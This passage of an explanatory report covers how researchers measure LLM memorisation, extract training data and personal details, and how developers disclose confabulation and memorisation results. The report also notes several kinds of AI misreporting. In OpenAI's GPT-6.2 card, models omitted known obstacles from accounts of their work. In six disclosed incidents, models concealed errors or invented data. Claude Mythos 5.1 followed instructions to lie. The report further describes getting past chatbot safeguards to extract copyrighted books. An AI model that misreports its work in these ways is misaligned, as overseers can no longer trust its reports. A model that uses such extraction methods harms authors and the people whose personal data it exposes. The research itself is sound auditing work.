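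Liu and colleagues' own results support much of this reply. They took a few random sequences that the new model could still complete, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates every time. Many of the sequences that remained after the strictest filter followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a smaller OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to how often a model could complete a page of a novel that had been removed from its training data.

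The experiment with damaged copies is harder to answer. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as seen if the training data contains a version within a chosen number of edits. A copy in which half the tokens are random would fall outside any small limit, so the original would count as unseen, even though the model clearly learned it from such copies. Liu and colleagues argue that a different measure of similarity would not fix this, because the definition would still ignore what can be learned about a text from the training set as a whole.

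The two sides also emphasise different questions. One is whether a model has encoded a passage, which a matched comparison can show without identifying the document it came from. The other is whether a particular document was necessary, which can be tested by deleting it and retraining the model. If hundreds of websites quote a page of a novel, a model may have memorised the page and still be able to complete it after being retrained without the novel. An author who wants the text out of the model's answers would need to know both facts.

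Researchers also disagree about whether some studies overstate memorisation. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls that study's measurement procedure invalid. The study's main measure counts any match of five or more consecutive words, and its prompts are detailed plot summaries that may supply some of those words. The study's researchers removed five-word runs that already appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble new matches from the summary's words.

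Cooper, who also led the work on matched comparisons, notes that the study did not test unseen books. Running the same procedure on recently published novels would show how many five-word matches occur without memorisation. The lack of such a test does not mean that fine-tuned models memorise little.

### The prior-aware metric

Unseen text that closely matches the candidates can be hard to find. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid the need for it by testing the same suffix after different prefixes. Their example is "The murder was committed by John Doe". A model may give "John Doe" a high probability simply because it is a common placeholder name. By their metric, a model has memorised a training sequence if

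P(suffix | prefix) > m

P(suffix | prefix)/P(suffix) > n

where m and n are thresholds that the tester chooses. The first condition requires the suffix to be likely after its real prefix. The second requires it to be much more likely there than elsewhere. Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(suffix) by averaging its probability after 5,000 random passages from the training data. A suffix with a probability of 50% after its own prefix and 10% elsewhere has a ratio of 5. If the probability elsewhere is only 0.01%, the ratio is 5,000. In their results, a sequence ending in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3.0, and one ending in "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

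The tests covered base models from the original Llama and OPT families. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest when the suffix was a four-token name. About 40% also failed in a set of sequences with 50-token suffixes, although each sequence appeared only once in the training data.

These shares are much higher than the 5% floor for 50-token suffixes in the Wikipedia experiment. The models, texts and thresholds differ, and so do the definitions of memorisation. For example, a model may have learned a software licence clause from thousands of copies and often produce it in unrelated contexts. The clause may count as common text under the prior-aware metric, but it will count as memorised in a matched comparison if unseen clauses of the same kind score lower.

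The ratio also fails to screen out text that is predictable only from its own prefix. Any competent model can continue the Roman numerals from I to XX with XXI, but it is very unlikely to produce XXI after a random web page, so the ratio would be high even if the model had never seen the full list. "Repeat after me" prompts have the same effect, because the repeated words are likely only after a prompt that contains them.

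To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues compared it with counterfactual memorisation, the difference between how well models predict a sequence with and without training on it. Counterfactual memorisation measures the effect of a particular sequence more directly, but requires retraining for each one. For 50 sequences and a model with 124 million parameters, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

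The prior-aware metric needs no retraining, which makes it useful for screening large numbers of sequences. But its threshold n comes from the average ratio for text that models predict easily, so the metric has no fixed false-positive rate. It also needs a random sample of the training data, which outsiders often lack, and Tiwari and colleagues did not extend the metric to post-trained models.

### Why membership inference gives weaker evidence

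Membership inference aims to determine whether a text was in a model's training data without requiring the model to output it. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text and classifies it as training data if the prediction is good enough. A positive result does not show that the model can output any of the text. Cooper and colleagues also describe their conformal test as a form of membership inference, but its score is based on generating a specific suffix.

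The method also works poorly on ordinary passages from very large training sets, which leave little trace in the model. Morris and colleagues found that its F1 score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell towards 0.5 as they added training data. Their formula predicts a score of 0.5 for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, a level that they say all contemporary language models reach. They tested the formula on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to commercial models is an extrapolation. The formula also describes the average passage, so a text with thousands of copies in the training data could be easier to detect.

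With small training sets, membership inference can be more sensitive than extraction. In some experiments, membership inference scored 0.97 even though the researchers could not extract any sequences.

More powerful versions compare the model with reference models, some trained on the text and some not. An outsider can't train hundreds of near-copies of a commercial model. Even with 256 reference models, counting how many score higher can't establish a false-positive rate below about 0.4%. One well-known method reaches lower rates by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, so its reliability depends on that assumption.

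Poorly matched controls have also made some published results look better than they were. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that training text differs systematically from unseen text in common test sets for membership inference. If all the unseen texts are newer, for instance, a method may succeed by detecting their dates. Exact 50-token matches are less vulnerable to this because unseen text rarely produces them. In the Wikipedia experiment, the only match among 5,000 controls came from a passage that contained older text.

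## Testing finished products and personal data

A tester who has only a commercial chatbot can't run most of the tests that work on open models. The product returns text without token probabilities. Chat training has taught the model to refuse some requests and to reply to messages, which makes it less likely to continue them. A filter may remove text after the model produces it. The developer controls most of the settings and seldom discloses the training data.

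### What chat training conceals

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary prompts can make a chat model seem to have memorised less than it has. They used such prompts to collect 50 million tokens of output from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied run of at least 50 tokens, compared with about 0.85% for a sibling model with less chat training.

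Nasr and colleagues then found a type of prompt, specific to the chat model, that made it output training data about 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. When they gave the chat model the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the sibling model completed 75%. The chat model had produced these passages earlier, so its weights must have encoded them, and the 3.5% mostly reflects its chat training. They concluded that the base model would have been easier to audit, but OpenAI had not released it.

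Their automated search for copies covered 9 terabytes of web text. In a sample of 494 outputs, it identified 70 as memorised, while a manual web search identified 150.

### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used the developers' programming interfaces rather than the chat apps. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

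| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

A direct request worked on Gemini and Grok, but it worked on Claude and GPT-4.1 only after the researchers got past the models' safeguards. The main part of the run cost about $120 for Claude and $2.44 for Gemini.

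Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table does not rank the products. Ahmed and colleagues explicitly decline to compare the products' overall risk. Changing only the settings greatly changed how much Gemini produced. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started from later chapters, so the low figure partly reflects where the refusals began.

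*Harry Potter* was also unusual. Most runs on books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and no run on any model recovered any of the romance novel *The Duchess War*. Claude reproduced more than 94% of three other books: *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed at the first step. They used only one control book, but a model is very unlikely to match 100 words of a book by chance.

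GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* used the novel's characters and followed its plot, but none of it met the standard for near-verbatim text. A tester who read it quickly could have mistaken it for copied text and reported a leak.

In *Gemini 2.5*, Google reported a low average rate of memorisation across more than 700,000 training documents. That low average is compatible with the recovery of three quarters of one novel.

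Developers have since replaced all four models, so these results can't show how the newer ones would perform. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies what they had found and waited 90 days before publishing, as Nasr and colleagues had done. After the 90 days, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, also reports that memorised books remain in commercial models' weights despite their safeguards, although Cooper's criticism of the paper's measurements applies to this claim too.

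### What an output filter does

An output filter compares a model's answer with a collection of texts and blocks the answer if too much of it matches. In 2022, the filter in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code.

A filter that looks for exact copies can let near-copies through. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a strict one to test this. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a short sequence on a list taken from the training data, and if so, makes the model generate a different token. The filter blocked every exact copy, but the models often produced a nearly identical passage, with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

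In a separate experiment without the filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as much memorisation when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. They warn that their similarity threshold may count some passages that a person would not consider copies, and miss some that a person would.

A filter blocks common phrases if its minimum match length is too short, and misses short secrets if it is too long. For example, a phone number has about a dozen characters, so a filter that requires 150 matching characters would miss it unless enough of the surrounding text also matched. A filter also cannot detect text that is missing from its collection.

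An output filter also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains the model without the filter can still try to extract the text.

### Testing the model and the filter separately

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 passages and a product reproduces five. The model may have memorised only those five, or it may have reproduced 100, of which a filter blocked 95. The measured rate is 0.5% in both cases, but if the filter failed, the product would reproduce 20 times as many passages in the second case.

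Telling them apart usually requires the developer's help. The tester can run three tests on the same list of passages:

- Run the model with the filter off, and record how many passages it reproduces exactly and how many nearly exactly.
- Send prepared texts straight to the filter, including exact copies, copies with a stated number of changes, and original writing. The share of copies that pass is the filter's miss rate, and the share of original writing it blocks is its false-alarm rate.
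- Run the complete product to see what reaches users.

The prepared near-copies are important because a filter can score 100% on exact copies and still miss most of what the model produces.

Outsiders can usually run only the third test, but the form of a response sometimes shows which safeguard acted. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material. A written refusal more often comes from the model's training.

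### Finding personal details in outputs

Testers usually begin with software that looks for patterns, such as the digits of a phone number or the @ sign in an email address. Such software misses details in unusual formats, such as an email address written with "AT" and "DOT", so Nasr and colleagues also used a language model to look for names, birthdays and social media accounts. They labelled 15,000 outputs and searched their web collection for each suspected detail.

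Real personal details appeared in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs with a suspected detail, 85.8% contained a real one. The suspected details in the other 14.2% may have been confabulated, but some were probably real and missing from the web collection, since it had also missed half of the copied text in the manual check. The prompts were designed to release training data, so the 16.9% figure does not indicate how often ordinary users saw such details.

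A confabulated detail can be correct by chance and so look like a leak. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct first digits of the phone numbers in a small town and makes up the last four. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A tester who asks for the numbers of 5,000 residents has about a 39% chance of getting at least one right by luck. Work email addresses are even easier to guess, because many employers use a fixed format such as first name, dot, surname.

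The tester can also run a matched comparison here, asking for the email addresses of long-standing staff and of employees who joined the company after the model's training data ended. If the chatbot is right as often for both groups, it is probably applying the company's email format rather than recalling memorised addresses. The tester should also turn search off and keep the addresses out of the prompt.

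A test for leaked phone numbers must also check that the number belongs to the person named. If a chatbot gives a real plumber's phone number as a doctor's, a tester who searches only for the number will wrongly conclude that the doctor's number has leaked.

### Rare leaks and low averages

*Gemini 2.5* and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describe a broad test for personal data. Google ran an automatic detector on the outputs it had classed as memorised and counted personal details of any severity. It found none, and described the rate for Gemini as "below our detection thresholds".

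Zero is a good result, but it doesn't rule out leaks. If the 700,000 documents in the Gemini test were a random sample and the detector missed nothing, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be about one document in 233,000, or about 4,300 in a training set of a billion. The test also used only the standard 50-token prefixes, and other prompts might bring out more.

An average leak rate doesn't show how serious each leak is. If one model reveals a shop's published phone number in 10 of 10,000 tests and another reveals a patient's diagnosis in 1 of 10,000, the second has the lower rate but the more serious problem. A useful report therefore lists leaks by type and severity, with the number of attempts for each. For the most serious leaks, the tester can repeat the prompt to estimate how easily someone else could obtain the same detail. European regulators also consider the likelihood of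 extraction when they decide whether a model counts as anonymous.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. *The Secret Sharer* puts the idea informally: a model trained on data that contains a secret must be similar to one trained without it. Formally, for any outcome, such as the model printing a certain phone number,

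probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without the example + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Developers achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the weights in a training step and by adding random noise.

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a Google model with 1 billion parameters, with ε at most 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one example to the training data can raise the probability of an outcome to at most about 7.4 times its original value, plus δ. If a model trained without a certain nine-digit number had a one in a billion chance of producing it, a model trained on one example containing it would have a chance of at most about 7.5 in a billion.

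The guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each copy of a repeated sequence counts separately. Some documents could appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data. Under the standard rule for combining copies, seven copies give a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which would raise the limit in the example to about 1 in 800. The real probability may be far lower than this worst case, but a person whose address appears on hundreds of pages gets little formal protection.

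Sinha and colleagues retested the model and found no exact or approximate memorisation in about a million training samples. They did detect memorisation in every earlier Gemma model they compared it with.

Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Overall, VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Because limiting memorisation makes rare facts harder to learn, a privately trained model may also confabulate more unless it learns to abstain.

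Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. This protects the fine-tuning data but not text the model memorised in pretraining. A buyer told that a model is "differentially private" should ask which stage of training the guarantee covers, and whether it protects a sequence, a document or a person.

### Removing memorised text after training

Retraining a large model without a certain text is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove chosen data from finished models instead, an approach called machine unlearning. If less of the text can be extracted afterwards, either the weights no longer encode it, or it is still there but harder to extract. The second is possible because the chat model that Nasr and colleagues tested rarely completed passages that it had certainly memorised.

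In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (November 2026), El Zein, Kumar and Henderson reported on a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They added a layer just before the step in which the model scores possible next tokens, and trained the layer to pass on less detailed information. For comparison, they tried an ordinary layer in the same position. The table shows how many overlapping passages from each book Llama 3.1 8B had at least a 0.1% chance of completing exactly.

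| Book | Original model | With an ordinary extra layer | With the new layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The reduction ranged from 97% for *The Fellowship of the Ring* to 33% for *Crime and Punishment*, so success on one book doesn't reliably predict success on another. The ordinary layer accounts for much of the effect. For *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, it cut the count from 262 to 129, compared with 126 for the new layer.

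The reduction also depended on the test settings. The new layer reduced exact matches for *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* from 15 to 1 with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, but only from 320 to 163 with 80-token prefixes and 20-token suffixes. These counts exclude near-copies, so the model may have switched to producing those, as Ippolito and colleagues' models did.

Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 59.8%, almost the same drop as with the ordinary layer. A Qwen model lost only 0.2 points. El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that memorised text became harder to extract, not that it was removed. Anyone with access to the weights could remove the layer and restore the original model.

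### How surrounding text changes extraction

Products often place other text, such as instructions or retrieved documents, before a user's words. Some earlier research suggested that retrieved documents reduce leaks, because the model can rely on them instead of its memory. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, from October 2026, tested this on three open-weight models and about 50,000 passages of web text. The researchers calculated the probability of each 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, then with a related document before the prefix, and then with an unrelated one.

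With 32-token prefixes, 116 suffixes were extractable from Llama 3 8B Instruct without a document and 95 with a related one. The reported overlap between the two groups implies that the document prevented 28 extractions and enabled seven. With 128-token prefixes, the total rose from 659 to 672, with 24 extractions prevented and 37 enabled. Most of the affected passages were close to the threshold, which was very permissive. A suffix that only just met it would have an even chance of appearing at least once in about six million attempts.

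A few changes were large. Given the start of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama had about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of continuing the poem word for word. The chance rose to about 1 in 6,700 when the start of the poem followed a retrieved text that included a question about words for people who love silence.

Chat formatting reduced measured memorisation far more than the documents did, but the main experiment left it out, so the experiment's counts do not apply directly to a chatbot. Still, a tester who uses only bare prompts may miss passages that become extractable in normal use. For a product that searches the web or reads customers' files, the test should include typical documents as well as an empty context. It should compare the results passage by passage, because different passages can leak even when the totals are similar.

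## What developers publish about the two risks

People outside an AI company learn about its tests mainly from system cards and launch announcements. OpenAI's recent cards include a test of factual errors but leave out most of the details readers need to interpret the results. Memorisation rates, which Google used to publish regularly, have become harder to find.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* is an online index of 28 cards from nine developers, for models released between April 2025 and September 2026. It presents them as trading cards so readers can compare models and look for gaps in the reporting. Sixteen are from OpenAI and Anthropic. The index also covers Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

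### Confabulation tests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards

OpenAI was still publishing SimpleQA results in October 2025, when it reported that accuracy had fallen from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate had risen from 49% to 52% after an update to GPT-5. Because SimpleQA is public, readers can work out whether such a change is likely to be due to chance. If OpenAI used all 4,326 questions and defined the hallucination rate as the share answered wrongly, the rise in that rate is about 2.8 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

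OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released in July, has only one test under the heading "Hallucinations", which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. The same test is also the only one in the card for GPT-6 Astra, the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Flagged conversations are closer to real use than trivia questions, but only OpenAI has them, so nobody else can repeat the test or run it on a competitor's model.

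OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a page on "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A model's false report that it finished a task is a confabulation in NIST's sense. A report that only leaves out an obstacle may contain no false statement, so a test of factual errors could miss the omission.

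Anthropic still reports closed-book results. It states in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Judged on accuracy alone, Mythos 5.1 would have looked like an improvement. Artificial Analysis found much the same pattern when it compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.

Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, separates "factual hallucinations" from "input hallucinations", according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. This appears to resemble the distinction between errors of fact and failures to match a document.

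| Card | Tests of false statements include |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 update, October 2025 | SimpleQA, with accuracy and hallucination rate |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged conversations; false reports about coding work; a broken search tool |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Omitted obstacles |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Factual errors; input errors; questions with false premises; pressure to back down |
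| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Closed-book factual questions; instructions to assert known falsehoods |

The last test in the table concerns lying more than confabulation. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow an instruction to lie when it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

### What the GPT-6 Astra card leaves out

The Astra card is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems. Its section on hallucinations has just over 100 words and a chart. In that section, OpenAI states that Astra makes "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no number in the text. OpenAI provides the missing details elsewhere in the card.

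| | Factual errors | Other tests in the same card |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Not stated in the text | 54,218 simulated coding tasks; 1,810 prompt-injection attacks |
| Result | Shown only in a chart | Serious misconduct flagged in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Grader | Not named | GPT-5.4 Thinking, for signs that a model was reasoning about how it would be graded |
| Uncertainty | Not stated in the text | 95% confidence intervals for refusals of adversarial prompts |
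| Search on or off | Not stated | Internet access described for several tests |

OpenAI can therefore report tests in this much detail when it chooses to. The user-flagged conversations are private, but OpenAI could publish how many it used and whether search was on without revealing what any of them said.

Comparing results across cards is also risky. OpenAI warns that its results for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that graders and test sets change over time. Two different error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in two cards therefore don't necessarily mean that either is a mistake.

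### Memorisation and training data

According to its table of contents, the first nine sections of OpenAI's Astra card cover safety, health, factual errors, alignment and monitoring, and the tenth turns to dangerous capabilities. None of the headings in the first nine sections mentions memorisation. The card states that OpenAI filtered the training data to reduce personal information, but it gives no estimate of how much remained or how much of it users could extract.

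OpenAI also describes its data in very general terms. Its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists three broad sources: the public internet, material obtained through partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. The corresponding passage about Astra mentions only "diverse datasets". A novelist could not tell from either description whether OpenAI had used their books.

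Google's Gemma 4 report similarly gives no memorisation rate, though it covers data filtering. When a developer publishes no result, readers can't tell whether it ran no test or ran one and kept the result private.

### The changing GPT-6 Astra figures

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 included results from an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini, writing for *Fortune*, used Internet Archive snapshots to trace how those results changed.

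OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time and then withdrew it. It blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage, and finally told *Fortune* that it could not disclose the reason, but that the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark figures. The first snapshot, from 2:23 p.m., showed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra, which was unchanged at 3:11 p.m. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.2%. By 5:20 p.m., when readers could finally open the post, the rates were 2% and 9.4%. When Forlini's article appeared the following evening, they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%.

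An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The spokesperson said the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. On one cybersecurity test, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, so it was considering a return to the original 5.5%. Forlini's article contains no such specific explanation for the hallucination rates.

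Whether chance could explain the change depends on the number of test prompts. With 200 prompts per run, a drop from 4.2% to 2% is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 1,000, it is about 2.8 standard errors, and a change in the test would be a more likely cause than chance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the system card has "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits the number of prompts.

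The test or its settings seem to have changed, because both models' rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 percentage points, and then returned to exactly their earlier values. A fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce those values, so OpenAI probably restored the old results. When the rates fell, the gap between the models hardly changed, from 8.0 points to 7.4, but the relative reduction that OpenAI could have advertised rose from about 66% to about 79%.

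Reuel and Hardy also described "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. They said a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. Forlini's evidence doesn't show that OpenAI did this with the hallucination benchmark, and some of the other changes favoured competitors. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's score on a test of medical questions rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. Its score on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8% in OpenAI's announcement.

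According to a note in the announcement, each score OpenAI reports is the best at any reasoning setting, which can make results look better even without reruns. If a model has a true error rate of 4% at each of five settings, and the developer tests each with 200 different prompts, the lowest of the five measured rates will average about 2.4%. In its August update to GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one a figure reflects.

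The benchmark's name may also mislead readers. OpenAI lists it among its alignment results, beside tests of whether a model circumvents restrictions. The same announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was about a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate what it could do. The benchmark's scores of 12.2% and 4.2% differ by a factor of 2.9, so the two are probably the same test. If so, the 4.2% measures false claims such as "I've checked your calendar" from a model with no access to a calendar, not factual errors such as a wrong date or drug dose.

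### Change logs for revised figures

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to benchmark scores are common because the model and the test settings are often still changing in the days before a launch. Chen would like companies that revise a figure to report what changed about the assessment.

OpenAI's system cards have change logs, but the entries vary in detail. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, "to correct for a misconfiguration". In the log entry, OpenAI doesn't explain the misconfiguration or list the old scores. Astra's score on the professional version of the test is 63.4% in the launch announcement and 64.7% in the corrected card, so 63.4% may be the uncorrected score.

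Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a better example. Two days after publication, Anthropic added an entry correcting the effort level at which Fable 5 had performed best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". The entry gives the old value, the new value and the section affected, and omits only the reason for the error.

A useful entry on the Astra hallucination rates would have needed only one or two sentences giving the date, both pairs of figures and what OpenAI had changed. If OpenAI had restored the original figures because the revised test was faulty, it should have recorded that in a second entry.

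### What NIST and the transparency index ask for

NIST's AI 600-1 suggests sharing the results of pre-deployment tests with relevant people, such as those with authority to approve a release. A developer could follow this suggestion without publishing anything. Its main benefit is that someone who can delay a launch sees the results.

In the same volume, NIST also suggests that organisations document the risks they can't measure quantitatively and explain why they can't, for example because of technological limits or a lack of resources. This advice is particularly useful for memorisation. A company that builds a product on another developer's model and has no access to the training data can't estimate what share of that data the model has memorised, but it can say so and report test results for chosen texts.

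The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers led by Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers added criteria and companies in the 2025 edition, so scores for the same companies did not necessarily fall by 18 points on average. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models after release.

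The index measures openness across many subjects, so it is only a rough guide to either risk. A company could score well overall and still omit the number of questions in its confabulation test. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is rarely wrong, since a developer can fully disclose a poor result.

### Reporting after launch

A system card describes a model at release, but developers keep changing their products. OpenAI created its Safety Evaluations Hub partly to address this. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company said the hub would let it share metrics, including hallucination rates, on an ongoing basis. Such a page is most useful if it keeps old results beside new ones and uses the same test for both.

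Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI published accounts of six incidents in which its models had concealed errors or invented data, along with a procedure for reporting later ones. Unlike an average error rate, an incident report can explain how a failure happened and what harm it did. But readers can't calculate an error rate from these six cases, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and readers don't know how many tasks the models completed without a problem.

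### Reasons for withholding test sets and data

Developers have good reasons to keep test questions private. Published questions can leak into training data, and Artificial Analysis has dropped the 600 questions it had released. Publishing user-flagged conversations can also identify people, even with names removed.

These reasons for withholding the questions don't justify withholding the number of questions, the grader's error rate, the search setting or the margin of error. A developer can also let an outside tester run the private questions, or publish a small sample and exclude it from the score. The sample would show readers what sort of questions the test contains, and whether "hallucination" refers to facts about the world or to the model's claims about its own abilities.

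Publishing the exact prompts that extract memorised private details could help attackers. The teams that extracted text from ChatGPT and from four commercial models therefore gave developers 90 days' notice before publishing. A developer that finds a weakness in its own model could likewise publish the extraction rate immediately and the method after fixing the problem.

The case for secrecy about training data is more mixed. A good mixture of data takes time and money to assemble, and a full description would help competitors copy it. A list of sources could also help copyright owners sue. The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason for secrecy to anyone but the developer, because disclosure would benefit people whose work or personal details the developer may have used.

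A memorisation rate reveals much less about the training data than a list of sources does. Google published such rates for several years without releasing its data. A breakdown by type of text reveals somewhat more, because a rate for novels confirms that the developer trained on novels. A developer that considers even this too sensitive could publish one overall rate and offer to test particular works for their authors. These tests would be useful because a single memorised book can have little effect on the overall rate.

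### An example of an adequate entry

The next table shows how a developer could report both risks on about one page. The model, Example-1, and all the figures are invented.

| | Confabulation (invented figures) | Memorisation (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Example-1, version of 3 March; default reasoning effort; search off | Same version; search and output filter off |
| Test material | 2,000 unpublished questions on 20 topics | 10,000 random training passages; 10,000 similar passages published after training ended |
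| Procedure | One answer per question; the prompt tells the model to abstain if unsure | 50-token prefix and suffix; at least a 0.1% chance of a match within five token edits |
| Marking | Named grader model; agreed with experts on 291 of 300 responses | Automatic comparison with the original text |
| Counts | 1,240 right, 300 wrong, 460 abstentions | 210 training passages and 5 unseen passages matched |
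| Main rate (95% interval) | 15.0% of all questions answered wrongly (13.4% to 16.6%) | 2.1% of training passages (1.8% to 2.4%) |
| Difficult cases, tested separately | 500 questions about obscure people: 140 wrong | 200 widely copied books: more than 10% of the text extractable from 7 |
| Finished product | 1,000 random conversations, search on: a major error in 4.0% of replies (2.8% to 5.2%) | Filter on, 20 attempts per passage: 3 of the 10,000 training passages reproduced |
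| Serious cases | 4 wrong drug doses | Private contact details in 6 matched passages; no health records |
| Not measured | Languages other than English, for lack of qualified graders | Text added during fine-tuning, because a supplier holds it |
| Changes | 20 March: main rate corrected from 13.1% to 15.0%; the grader had accepted some wrong years | None |

Because the confabulation entry gives all three counts, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. Wrong answers made up 19.5% of the answers Example-1 gave and 39.5% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Deducting three points for each error, as for a 75% confidence threshold, gives it a score of 62 − 45 = 17 points per 100 questions.

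Judging by the unseen passages, ordinary prediction could explain only about 5 of the 210 matches in the memorisation entry. The test of the finished product gives a much lower figure, but the filter may not account for the whole difference. A suffix with a 0.1% chance of appearing in one attempt has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 20, so many of the 210 passages might not have appeared even with the filter off.

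A developer that has run the tests already has most of this information, and none of it reveals a question or a training passage. The expert marking and the unseen passages take extra work, which a small company may be unable to do. It could skip that work and record those rows under "Not measured". A developer that ran no memorisation test could replace the whole column with one sentence saying so and explaining why.

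## What laws, regulators and courts require

EU and US rules cover testing, disclosure and liability for harm, though some do not apply yet. Neither EU nor US law requires a developer to publish an entry like the one for Example-1, or sets a maximum rate of confabulation or extraction.

| Type | Rule | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests | In force |
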